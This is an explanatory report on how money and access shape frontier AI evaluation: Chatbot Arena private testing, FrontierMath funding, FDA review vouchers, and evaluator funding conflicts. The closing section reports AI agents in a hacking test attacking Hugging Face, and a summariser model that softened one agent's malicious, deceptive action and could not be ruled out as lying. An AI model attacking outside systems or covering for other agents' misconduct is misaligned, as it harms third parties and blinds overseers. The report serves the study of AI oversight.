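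The regulator shouldn't be last to get access, even though it has little software of its own that the public depends on. If access depended only on vulnerable code, the regulator would have to ask the bank how dangerous the model is. It doesn't need to scan millions of lines of code. A few supervised accounts on the developer's own computers could show it what the model can do, with much less risk of a leak. The developer could therefore admit the regulator at the same time as the bank, and has little security reason to make it wait.

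Need-based rules can still favour rich organisations. Anthropic required each new Glasswing partner to meet its security requirements before getting access. That is sensible for a dangerous model, but a bank probably meets them already, while a hospital might need new equipment and staff. Free credits wouldn't pay for that. A developer or government that wanted to admit small organisations would also have to fund their security, or let them work through a trusted intermediary.

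### OpenAI's plan to cut off Cursor

Even a large customer with a contract can lose access. OpenAI had supplied models to Cursor, an AI coding tool, for nearly four years. On 14 August 2026, SpaceX, which competes with OpenAI through SpaceXAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor. Two weeks later, OpenAI gave notice that it would end the contract on 12 November and supply no new models, including Astra, before then.

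OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gave a lack of trust as the reason. It said that Twitter, after Elon Musk bought it, had broken a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI, now SpaceXAI, had violated OpenAI's terms of service. Twitter and xAI both now belong to SpaceX. The Cursor contract let OpenAI cancel for a limited time after Cursor changed owners. OpenAI argued that Astra's abilities made it more important to know how customers would use the model.

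OpenAI also had a commercial interest because it sells Codex, a competing coding tool. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) concluded that the decision turned model access into a "competitive instrument". Both explanations could be true. Programmers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly, which would have reduced the harm to them but also kept their business with OpenAI.

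OpenAI never cut Cursor off. On 12 November it extended access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December the two companies announced a new agreement, which *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) describes as a reversal. The tool, now called Grok Build, offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. OpenAI said the agreement included stronger protections on how SpaceX could use its models and their outputs, but gave few details. Neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, so outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reversed its decision because of better safeguards or more money.

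The dispute was about contracts and competition, and there is no sign that Cursor had criticised OpenAI's safety work. But it shows how much a user's protection depends on its contract and bargaining power. Cursor had 76 days' notice and an owner rich enough to negotiate. When Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 in June, its customers had no notice, and a small hospital network would have had little bargaining power.

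## Extra attempts, advance sight of questions and faster review

Apart from access to models, a rich developer might gain an advantage in tests by trying many times and keeping the best result, seeing the questions beforehand, or getting its result sooner than competitors. There is little direct evidence of this in AI safety testing. The best evidence comes from a public ranking of chatbots, a mathematics benchmark and American drug regulation.

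### Meta's 27 private entries

Chatbot Arena is a website that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Anyone can ask a question there, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site calls each comparison a *battle*. LMArena, the group that runs the site, has since become a company called Arena. Developers often cite the site's rankings when they launch a model, so a high ranking has commercial value.

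Some models face stronger opponents than others, so counting wins would be unfair. The site instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model *i* a strength πᵢ and assumes that the chance of *i* beating *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

LMArena estimates each model's strength from all the votes and converts it into points. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their battles, and one that leads by 10 points about 51%.

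In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed about 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers. From January to March 2025 they also collected about 5,800 battles directly from the site, which let them count unreleased models. Meta had 27 unreleased models on the main ranking shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on a separate ranking for tasks with images. Google had ten on the main ranking, Reka, a small start-up, had one, and academic laboratories had none.

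A developer could withdraw any of these models, and LMArena published scores only for publicly available models. Meta could therefore test 27 models and publish one score. The conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* does not name the company, but adds that the model it released took second place. Singh and colleagues did not have the private models' scores, so their data cannot show how much choosing among them helped Meta.

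The researchers measured the effect with their own models instead. Most of the team worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the ranking, so they had an interest in the outcome. They submitted two copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena that they were identical. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both strong candidates for release in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

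### How much luck is worth

The gap between the identical copies' scores can only be luck, and a developer with more entries has more chances to be lucky. Suppose it submits *N* equally good versions, and random variation in the votes gives each a normally distributed score with standard deviation σ. If each score falls below *x* with probability *F*(*x*), they all do with probability *F*(*x*)ᴺ. This probability shrinks as *N* grows, so the highest score tends to rise. On average, the best of ten exceeds the true score by about 1.5σ and the best of 27 by about 2.0σ.

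The value of σ depends on the number of votes. The scores of the identical copies had margins of error of about ±21 points, which implies a σ of about 11 if these were 95% intervals. LMArena has estimated that testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, which implies a σ of about 5.

| Versions tested | Average gain from luck | If σ is 5 points | If σ is 11 points |
|---|---|---|---|
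| 3 | 0.8σ | 4 | 9 |
| 10 | 1.5σ | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.0σ | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.2σ | 11 | 25 |

A 10-point gain represents a tiny difference in quality, but it can move a model up several places when many models have similar scores.

The 38-point gap between the two versions of Aya-Vision-32B is about 2.2 times its standard error, so the versions probably differed in quality. If so, private testing helped Cohere find its better model, and a developer that releases the better model has earned the higher score.

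Singh and colleagues also simulated the advantage of private testing, but they give inconsistent figures for it, about 100 points from testing ten versions and about 50 from testing 20. By the arithmetic above, the first requires a standard deviation of about 65 points between versions and the second about 27, so the result depends heavily on the assumed spread. In another of their simulations, a weaker family of models can outrank a stronger one if only the weaker family's developer can choose among several private scores. It therefore matters who knows that private testing is available.

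### The organisers' reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed both the size of the effect and the charge of favouritism. The organisers pointed out that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread in their simulation, and that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped. They also argued that any bias fades as new users vote. They added that the rules had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many private versions as the site had room for. They said they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

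LMArena is probably right that luck alone adds little once thousands of people have voted. But an equal right to submit models doesn't give everyone an equal opportunity. A university group with one model cannot use a right to test 27, even if testing is free, and LMArena itself explained that larger laboratories submit more models because they develop more.

Fresh votes also don't help if the developer releases a different model from the one people voted on. The Llama 4 Maverick entry on the ranking was an experimental version that Meta had customised to please human voters. The organisers said Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model (quoted in Willison, 2025). They added Meta's downloadable version to the ranking and promised to update their rules. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, then Meta's departing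 chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that Llama 4's results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

The organisers have since changed some of their rules. By September 2025, LMArena was marking the score of any model it had tested anonymously as preliminary until enough people had voted after the model's release. It also kept a public list of retired models. Under rules Arena published in April 2026, developers can put a model on the ranking up to two weeks before its public release, but only if they confirm in writing that it is identical to the model they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the score until it has tested the released model.

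Arena still lets a developer test several private versions, subject to capacity, and does not publish the scores of versions the developer never releases. Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three private versions at a time. Even without these changes, new votes after release remove much of the effect of luck. If Arena combines old and new votes, a lucky gain of 10 points falls to about 5 once the model has received as many votes after release as before. Readers still cannot see how many versions a developer tried.

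### Repeating a safety test

The same arithmetic is more worrying when a test has a pass mark. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of wrongly passing a safety test. If its developer can take the test 27 times, and the results are independent, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 75%

If a test wrongly passes a system one time in 20, the chance of at least one wrong pass is 14% with three independent tries and 40% with ten. A developer that reported only the successful try could still truthfully claim to have passed a test with a 5% error rate.

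The results of repeated tests are often not independent. A model that fails because it knows how to make a weapon will probably fail again, so a developer gains little from repeating the test unless it changes the model between attempts.

An evaluator can limit lucky passes by requiring the model to pass a final test on fresh questions, whatever its earlier results. The unsafe model's chance of passing at least one of 27 earlier tries and then the final test is about 4%. The evaluator could instead make each test stricter. To keep the total chance of wrongly passing an unsafe model at 5% over 27 independent tries, the chance on each try could be only 0.19%. Both methods require the evaluator to know how many tries there were, which is difficult if the developer runs the tests itself or takes its model to a more lenient evaluator.

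Chatbot Arena is only partly like a safety test. It is meant to find the model people like best, so using it to choose the best of several candidates can be legitimate. A safety evaluator usually wants to know the worst thing a model does, so one serious failure matters even if the other 26 runs went well. Votes cast after release can also correct a lucky Arena score, but by then a dangerous model would already be in use. The study shows how unequal numbers of attempts can distort a published result, but not that any developer has repeated a safety test until its model passed by luck.

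### Arena questions as training data

Private entries also let developers see what questions people were likely to ask. A developer that connects its model to Arena through its own API can keep every question sent to it. When Cohere entered three versions instead of one, its share of the site's questions rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%.

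How often the site showed each model also mattered. On some days, a single model from OpenAI or Google took part in up to 34% of battles, while Reka's highest share was 3.3%. LMArena said it showed the best models more often to improve users' experience. Under its 2026 rules, public models usually have an equal chance of appearing, with adjustments for new and leading ones.

Old questions are useful because people ask them again. Of the questions Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To see how much training on Arena data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small model, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples coming from Arena. They compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from the site. The version without Arena data won 23.5% of comparisons, the 30% version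 won 42.7% and the 70% version won 49.9%.

The same training did not help on MMLU, a general knowledge test, where the score fell slightly from 66.5% to 65.9% for the version with the most Arena data. This suggests that the model had learned what ArenaHard rewards. LMArena objected that another AI model, not human voters, had judged the ArenaHard answers. The objection is fair, and the result shows that training on similar questions can raise an ArenaHard score, but not that Google or OpenAI rose in the public ranking this way.

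The site also retired open models more often than closed ones. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing, including 80% of closed models and 88–89% of open ones. LMArena officially listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through, as the kinds of question changed, altered the ranking of the others. The difference in retirement rates is modest, so it is weaker evidence of an advantage for rich developers than the counts of private entries.

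### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

OpenAI got a more direct look at test questions by funding a benchmark, FrontierMath, which consists of several hundred unpublished problems that Epoch AI collected with mathematicians' help. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of the problems, while earlier models had solved less than 2%. The public learned on the same day that OpenAI had funded the benchmark.

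A contractor for Epoch then complained online that many of the mathematicians had not known about this. They had signed agreements to keep the problems secret, and most believed that only Epoch would use them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Tamay Besiroglu, an associate director of Epoch, apologised and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the material.

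According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and could see all of them, along with the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch was holding back. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly as the sponsor. The contract did not stop Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, and Epoch accepted that it should have done so more systematically.

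The held-back set was unfinished when OpenAI announced o3's score. The Decoder reported that Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI had reported the score accurately, but told critics that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had tested the model on that set. A developer that promises not to train on the problems could still use them to decide which kinds of mathematics to add to its training data, or to choose between two versions of a model.

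Epoch has since published separate results for the problems that OpenAI can see and those that Epoch holds back. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems in Tier 4, the hardest tier, along with their solutions. Epoch withheld both the problems and solutions for the other 20. In Tiers 1–3, OpenAI had all 290 problems but only 237 of the solutions.

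| OpenAI model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where Epoch held them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, best of two runs | Tier 4 | 11% | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

In Tier 4, OpenAI's models did worse on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the held-back problems. This is reassuring, because they should have done better if they had benefited from the solutions. However, the held-back problems may be easier for AI, which could hide a small benefit. Comparing OpenAI's results with those of other developers' models on both groups of problems would help to distinguish these explanations.

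In Tiers 1–3 the gap is in the direction a leak would produce. Epoch found that neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's gaps was statistically significant. With 53 solutions held back, a gap of ten percentage points is about 1.3 times its standard error, and a gap would need to be about 15 points to be convincing. All three models are newer than o3, so these tests cannot establish how o3 got its 25%.

OpenAI's money bought exclusive access to test questions, and the contract delayed public knowledge of that access. There is no good evidence that the access raised a score. The money also helped create a test that Epoch has used on many companies' models. Epoch says it approached several possible funders before making the agreement.

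### Keeping test questions hidden

Epoch AI now discloses OpenAI's exclusive access alongside FrontierMath results. In June 2026, it corrected or removed 42% of the problems because of errors. It has published only 12 of the 338 problems in the revised version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, and normally reports scores on the rest. According to Epoch AI's client list, OpenAI also commissioned a FrontierMath data audit in 2026, but it is unclear from the list whether the audit led to the corrections.

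An unpublished question is no longer fully secret once an evaluator sends it to a closed model, because the developer may be able to record it and ask its own experts to solve it. The evaluator can ask the developer to promise not to keep records, or use each question only once. If the model is open-weight, the evaluator can run the test on its own machines without showing the developer anything.

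Another approach is to use questions that nobody can answer yet, such as the Erdős problems that Adamczewski and Bloom chose, because there is no answer key to steal. A separate Epoch benchmark of unsolved problems uses *verifiers*, programs that check whether a proposed solution works. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page offers access to the verifiers for a fee, on uniform, non-exclusive terms. This is fairer to OpenAI's competitors than the original arrangement was, but paying developers still benefit, because they can check as many attempts as they like in private.

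Secrecy is harder to maintain in safety testing because a developer needs to see what went wrong to fix it. An evaluator that finds 40 jailbreaks could show the developer 30 and keep ten for the retest. The model should block most of those ten if the developer has repaired the underlying weakness, but probably won't if the developer has only trained it to refuse the other 30. The ten withheld jailbreaks may go unrepaired for longer, so the evaluator would have to reveal them soon after the retest.

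### Paying for faster drug reviews

In the United States, drug companies openly pay for faster review. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 required them to pay the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a fee with most new drug applications. The FDA used the money to hire reviewers and in return accepted target dates for its decisions. A company owes the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug. According to a 2002 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

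These fees speed up review of all applications, while a *priority review voucher*, which Congress created in 2007, speeds up one company's application. The FDA normally aims to decide on standard drugs within ten months and on priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement in treatment, within six. For drugs with new active ingredients, both periods start about two months after the application arrives. A company can earn a voucher by winning approval for a treatment for a tropical disease or a rare childhood disease, or for a countermeasure against threats such as anthrax. It can then sell the voucher or use it to get priority review for any other drug, and the FDA lets buyers resell unused vouchers repeatedly.

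The price of a priority review voucher has varied with supply. AbbVie set the record by paying about $350 million in 2015, and Gilead paid less than $338 million the following year, according to Citeline's *Priority Review Vouchers Appear To Be Dropping In Price*. Prices later fell much further. Fierce Pharma's *Bavarian Nordic's $160M FDA speedy review voucher sale shows prices keep rising* reported a $160 million sale in June 2025, when the supply of new vouchers for childhood diseases was in doubt. The programme that awards them had lapsed in late 2024, and Congress restored it on 3 February 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *FDA Grants First Voucher Under Restored Pediatric Disease Program* (2026).

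Jazz Pharmaceuticals sold a voucher in 2025 for $200 million, the highest price in almost a decade, according to BioSpace's *Jazz Sells Priority Review Voucher for $200M*. A Fortress subsidiary agreed to sell one for $205 million in February 2026, according to Fierce Pharma's *Fortress sells FDA voucher for $205M after Zycubo approval last month*. Rocket had sold another for $180 million by April, according to Fierce Pharma's *Rocket sells priority review voucher for $180M after Kresladi gene therapy approval*.

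A voucher that costs $205 million and saves about four months costs the buyer roughly $1.7 million for each day saved. Almost all of this money goes to the seller. The FDA charges just under $2 million to use a voucher in the 2026 financial year, down from about $2.5 million the year before, according to Lachman Consultants' *Fee Rate Announced for Using a Priority Review Voucher* (2025). The regulator therefore has little financial reason to please the buyer. By December 2025, the FDA had issued 106 vouchers and companies had used 61, according to the unofficial tracker *Priority Review Voucher Watch*.

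The buyer of a voucher gets an earlier decision, but not necessarily a favourable one. Vouchers can also affect other applicants, because the FDA has a limited number of reviewers. FDA officials told the GAO in 2016 that vouchers made it harder to set public health priorities, because staff had to give priority to drugs that would not otherwise have qualified. The benefit of the scheme is that it rewards work on diseases whose patients are too few or too poor to attract much investment.

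The FDA's newer *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* relies more on official judgement. The agency chooses products that serve national health priorities and aims to decide on them within one or two months. Review teams make their own recommendations and discuss them with a council of officials, and the usual FDA centre makes the final decision. Companies cannot sell these vouchers, so a rich company cannot buy one, but the scheme makes a good relationship with the government more valuable.

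### Did the deadlines make drugs less safe?

The strongest evidence of harm concerns decisions made just before a deadline. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before its deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds that a company later withdrew a drug for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the first group. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.3 to 27.8, because few drugs are ever withdrawn. FDA staff replied that they found no significant link after correcting errors in the data, but Carpenter and colleagues stood by their conclusion.

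Such a pattern could arise because reviewers were rushed or because the applications were difficult. If a drug has worrying side effects, reviewers may need all the time they have, and the drug may cause more problems later regardless of the deadline. In *The Risk We Bear* (2008), the economist Mary Olson studied review speed more generally and found that faster reviews were associated with more reports of serious adverse reactions.

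Comparisons of drugs approved before and after 1992 give mixed results. Frank and colleagues (2014) found that about 27 of every 100 drugs approved after the fees began went on to receive a serious new warning or leave the market, compared with about 21 before. In 2002, the GAO counted only safety withdrawals and found a much smaller change, from 3.10% of new drugs in the eight years before the law to 3.47% in the eight years after. Neither comparison can separate the effect of the fees from changes in the drugs or in how closely doctors and regulators watched for side effects.

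Delay also harms patients, and a count of withdrawals leaves out that harm. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that faster access under the law saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Its extreme upper estimate of the years of life lost to drugs that companies later withdrew was about 56,000. On these figures, the law did more good than harm, even if faster reviews let through some drugs that slower reviews would have stopped.

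The evidence suggests that money made drug reviews faster and that tight deadlines may have made some decisions worse, though the size of that effect is disputed. These studies cover deadlines and fees in general and do not test whether drugs reviewed with a purchased voucher were less safe than similar drugs without one.

The FDA can refuse to approve a drug and can miss its target date if it needs more evidence. SecureBio had four days with GPT-6 Astra and no power to delay the release. This difference affects how well drug fees fit AI, for which some people see them as a model. More money might help a reviewer in SecureBio's position, but a promise to finish sooner would not.

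### Is there a market for evaluation slots?

No public AI institute is known to sell evaluation slots, or to have given a company an earlier slot because it paid or was rich. UK AISI and CAISI have no known equivalent of a priority review voucher. This does not prove that no favouritism occurs, because outsiders cannot see every request for a test, how long each developer waited or why an institute chose one model over another.

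Rich developers probably receive many of the testing slots without buying them, because an institute that looks for the most dangerous abilities will start with the most capable models, and companies with a lot of compute train most of those. A poorer developer whose model goes untested misses the chance to learn about its faults, but also escapes scrutiny. Showing favouritism would require two models of similar capability and risk, ready at about the same time, and evidence that wealth or a relationship decided which was tested first.

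Private evaluators can charge for faster evaluations more openly. LMArena sells developers and other businesses a service called *AI Evaluations*, with committed delivery times. The service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), but customers pay for what they use and may not keep spending at that rate. LMArena promises to rank every publicly released model by the same method, whether or not its developer is a customer. No one has shown that paying customers get better rankings, but the company now earns money from some of the developers it ranks.

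## Who pays the evaluators

Arena earns money from some of the developers it ranks, and most safety evaluators face a similar conflict of interest. An evaluator that refuses developers' money has to find a donor, a government or another customer, any of whom may have interests of their own.

### Fees, free credits and dependence

*Direct payment* is money that a developer gives an evaluator for its work, as Anthropic does with Accenture. *Payment in kind*, such as free API credits, saves the evaluator money, but the credits work only on that developer's models. *Contingent payment* depends on the result, such as a bonus if the model passes. SecureBio refuses such payments, and the researchers' public letter of September 2026 would rule them out for every embedded evaluator.

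A fixed fee can still work like a contingent one if the developer decides each year whether to hire the same evaluator again, because this year's findings might affect next year's fee. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described to CNBC (2026) the worry of an auditor with an unfavourable report: "Is my business going to dry up?"

An evaluator *depends* on a developer if it could not do its work without that developer's continued support, financial or otherwise. The law professor Lawrence Lessig argued in *Republic, Lost* (2011) that dependence can corrupt an institution even if nobody in it takes a bribe. His main example is the American Congress. Members need donations to win elections, so they spend much of their time with donors and learn what donors dislike. They can adjust their behavior to suit donors without selling a vote, and perhaps without noticing.

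Lessig gave a fuller definition in *"Institutional Corruption" Defined* (2013). An influence corrupts an institution if it is systematic and either diverts the institution from its purpose or makes it worse at achieving that purpose, even if the influence is legal and most people consider it ethical. Weakening the public's trust also counts if the institution needs that trust to do its job.

A safety evaluator's purpose is to find out what a model does and tell the people who need to know. On Lessig's account, dependence on a developer would corrupt an evaluator that avoided a question or softened a sentence to keep the developer's goodwill. The part of his account about trust is harder to apply, because a critic can make people distrust an honest evaluator just by listing its donors. Losing trust is harmful, but it isn't evidence that the evaluator's work has changed.

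### The funders behind 519 evaluations

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that carried it out and its funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, so the most common payer was the developer, through wages and computing bills. The remaining evaluations numbered about 166, or a little over two per system card.

The same outside evaluators work with multiple developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) similarly describes a small number of specialised private evaluators alongside a few government agencies. A small set of foundations, companies and governments provides much of the funding, and evaluators sometimes receive money from developers whose models they help to test.

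The mapping can include only what evaluators and funders disclose, and they may have legitimate reasons to keep some information private. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), for example, lists funding among the information that its staff sort into six levels of confidentiality. The 68% figure also gives every evaluation equal weight, whether it is a short automated test or a month of expert red teaming. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* points out that developing a test is not always separate from conducting it, but a developer that runs a university's benchmark does the testing itself with questions that somebody else paid for.

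*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* also reports that funding was significantly more concentrated than chance allocation would produce. This would be expected even if no funder wanted influence, because foundations differ greatly in size and few of them support AI safety. The finding does show that many evaluators would be in trouble if the same few funders lost interest, but it isn't evidence that any funder changed a result.

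### Donations, contracts and investors

METR has gone further than most evaluators in refusing developers' money. According to METR, it is funded by donations, plus a small income from advising the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose AI. Its donors include the Audacious Project, the Pew Charitable Trusts and UK AISI. It has taken no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers, or donations made at their direction. But it uses "significant free tokens" from developers for its evaluations, research and engineering.

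Donors recently committed $71 million to METR within six months, while its contributions for all of 2024 were $13.6 million, according to CNBC. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a commitment may cover several years.

METR still has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, explains in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR needs people who might otherwise work at frontier companies, and that fundraising limits its recruiting as those companies offer "skyrocketing" pay. A rich developer can therefore make outside evaluation more expensive by raising its own salaries. Barnes has also acknowledged that METR is "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives".

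Apollo Research's four-month project at OpenAI will take 24 person-months of skilled work. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI has promised the tools and compute for independent testing, so Apollo receives at least payment in kind. Anyone judging Apollo's independence would also want to know who pays the salaries and whether Apollo could afford to quit halfway through.

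Commercial evaluators earn fees or raise money from investors. Vals AI, which builds tests of how well models perform in specific industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August, according to CNBC. Investment can let a young company operate for a while without relying on customers. But investors expect a return, so the company eventually has to sell something, and frontier developers are among the richest potential buyers.

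Government evaluators do not need fees from developers, though charities sometimes pay for work that governments use. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, describes a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for a six-month project testing whether models manipulate people. Apart is doing the work for the EU AI Office. The grant gives the regulator tests it might not otherwise have had in time, but it also means private donors help decide which dangers the regulator can measure first.

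Donors can also lose interest. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for a large system of outside assessment. METR's recent fundraising success weakens the concern about size for METR, but probably not for lesser-known groups.

### Accenture's two roles

Accenture is the clearest case of an evaluator with a financial interest in the developer it evaluates. Under a September agreement, its AI business Faculty will test Anthropic's models and safeguards and assess the models' alignment. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays for this directly because of the work's "importance and urgency". Anthropic said the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

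Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. This is planned investment, not a fee, but Anthropic's $1 billion would average $200 million a year, about 15 times what METR received in 2024.

Anthropic and Accenture already had a much broader relationship. Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group to help other companies use Claude and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture employees on it. Accenture therefore earns money when businesses adopt Claude, and a frightening safety report could make those businesses hesitate.

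An evaluator in this position would not meet the conditions in the researchers' letter. According to AFP, the researchers ask that embedded evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers and that those developers not own or govern them. By 18 September, the day Anthropic announced the partnership, the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, whose work helped to create modern AI.

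Some invented figures show why the other business matters. Suppose a firm makes a profit of $1 million a year from evaluating a developer's models and $20 million from consulting that depends on the same developer. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing both by ten percentage points, its expected cost is

0.10 × ($1 million + $20 million) = $2.1 million

That amount is more than twice the firm's annual profit from evaluation. A rule covering only the evaluation fee would not address most of the financial pressure on the firm.

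There is a reasonable argument that a large evaluator can stay independent of the developer that pays it. The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo suggested in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981) that large audit firms have less reason to favour any one client, because doing so would risk their reputation with all the others. Accenture is large enough that it could survive losing Anthropic as a client. The partnership is non-exclusive, and Accenture plans to do similar work for other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. A firm that wants business from several developers, and the public's confidence, has something to lose if it covers up a serious danger.

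The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 is a warning against relying on an auditor's size to keep it independent. In 2000, Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million for auditing the company and $27 million for other work. These fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but Enron was a very important client for the Houston partners who handled the account. Accenture could reduce the same risk by making sure that the pay and promotion of anyone who evaluates Claude don't depend on selling services built on it.

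Accenture has a conflict of interest, and both companies have disclosed their relationship. No one has shown that the conflict has changed a finding.

### Donors who invested in developers

METR avoids Accenture's problem, but critics have questioned its donors. One critic, former White House AI adviser David Sacks, pointed to METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP. METR replied that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because an investor in Anthropic need not be an AI company or an executive of one.

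Two early investors in Anthropic are publicly linked to METR's funding. METR lists among its supporters Schmidt Sciences, which was co-founded by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. It also lists grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is the main source of the grants that the Fund recommends. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021, and Schmidt took part. This does not establish what stake, if any, either man holds today.

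A donor who owns a large stake in an AI developer could have a financial interest in what an evaluator reports. Suppose someone owns $1 billion of a developer's shares and gives an evaluator $5 million. If a harsh report lowered the share price by 1%, the donor would lose $10 million, twice the grant. The donor might also want harsh reports about the company's competitors.

The stake could affect a report, though, only if the evaluator knew or guessed what the donor wanted and feared losing the grant. METR has many donors, which makes that less likely. It also published a critical review of Anthropic's risk report in May, so its donors' investments have not always kept it from criticizing the company. On the evidence so far, it is possible that donors with stakes in developers influence evaluators. This would be easier to assess if evaluators named their large donors and disclosed those donors'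 holdings.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The hardest case involves no fee. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. To investigate, OpenAI brought in METR staff members Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was working for METR under contract. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

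| Term | What METR and OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Payment | METR took no fee, but used about $400,000 in free API credits |
| Time | Six days on OpenAI's premises, after an initial plan for two |
| Period examined | OpenAI chose 26 June to 13 July |
| Questions | Both sides agreed on seven, including one that OpenAI requested |
| Data | OpenAI supplied about 1,300 agent transcripts and a large set of messages; METR could ask for more |
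| Interviews | The team spoke in some depth with nine researchers |
| Publication | METR could describe the general scope and terms; OpenAI could redact anything else that was not public |

The free credits were probably the least important part of METR's dependence on OpenAI. They were worth about 0.6% of the $71 million METR had raised, so it could have paid for them. OpenAI also gave METR terms that an ordinary customer could not have bought. It raised METR's usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and switched off the safeguards that had interfered with METR's analysis.

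METR needed so many tokens because people could not have read the transcripts in time. Many ran to several million tokens. Even if each had only one million, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours per transcript. Reading 1,300 of them would take about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 years of full-time work.

The team therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Copies of Sol also made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. One of its summaries did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. METR noticed no deliberate lying by Sol, but could not rule it out and was not confident that it would have caught such lying.

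A model from another developer might have avoided that conflict. But OpenAI had good reason not to send confidential transcripts to a competitor's computers. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's own machines would have solved both problems, though a weaker model might have made more mistakes.

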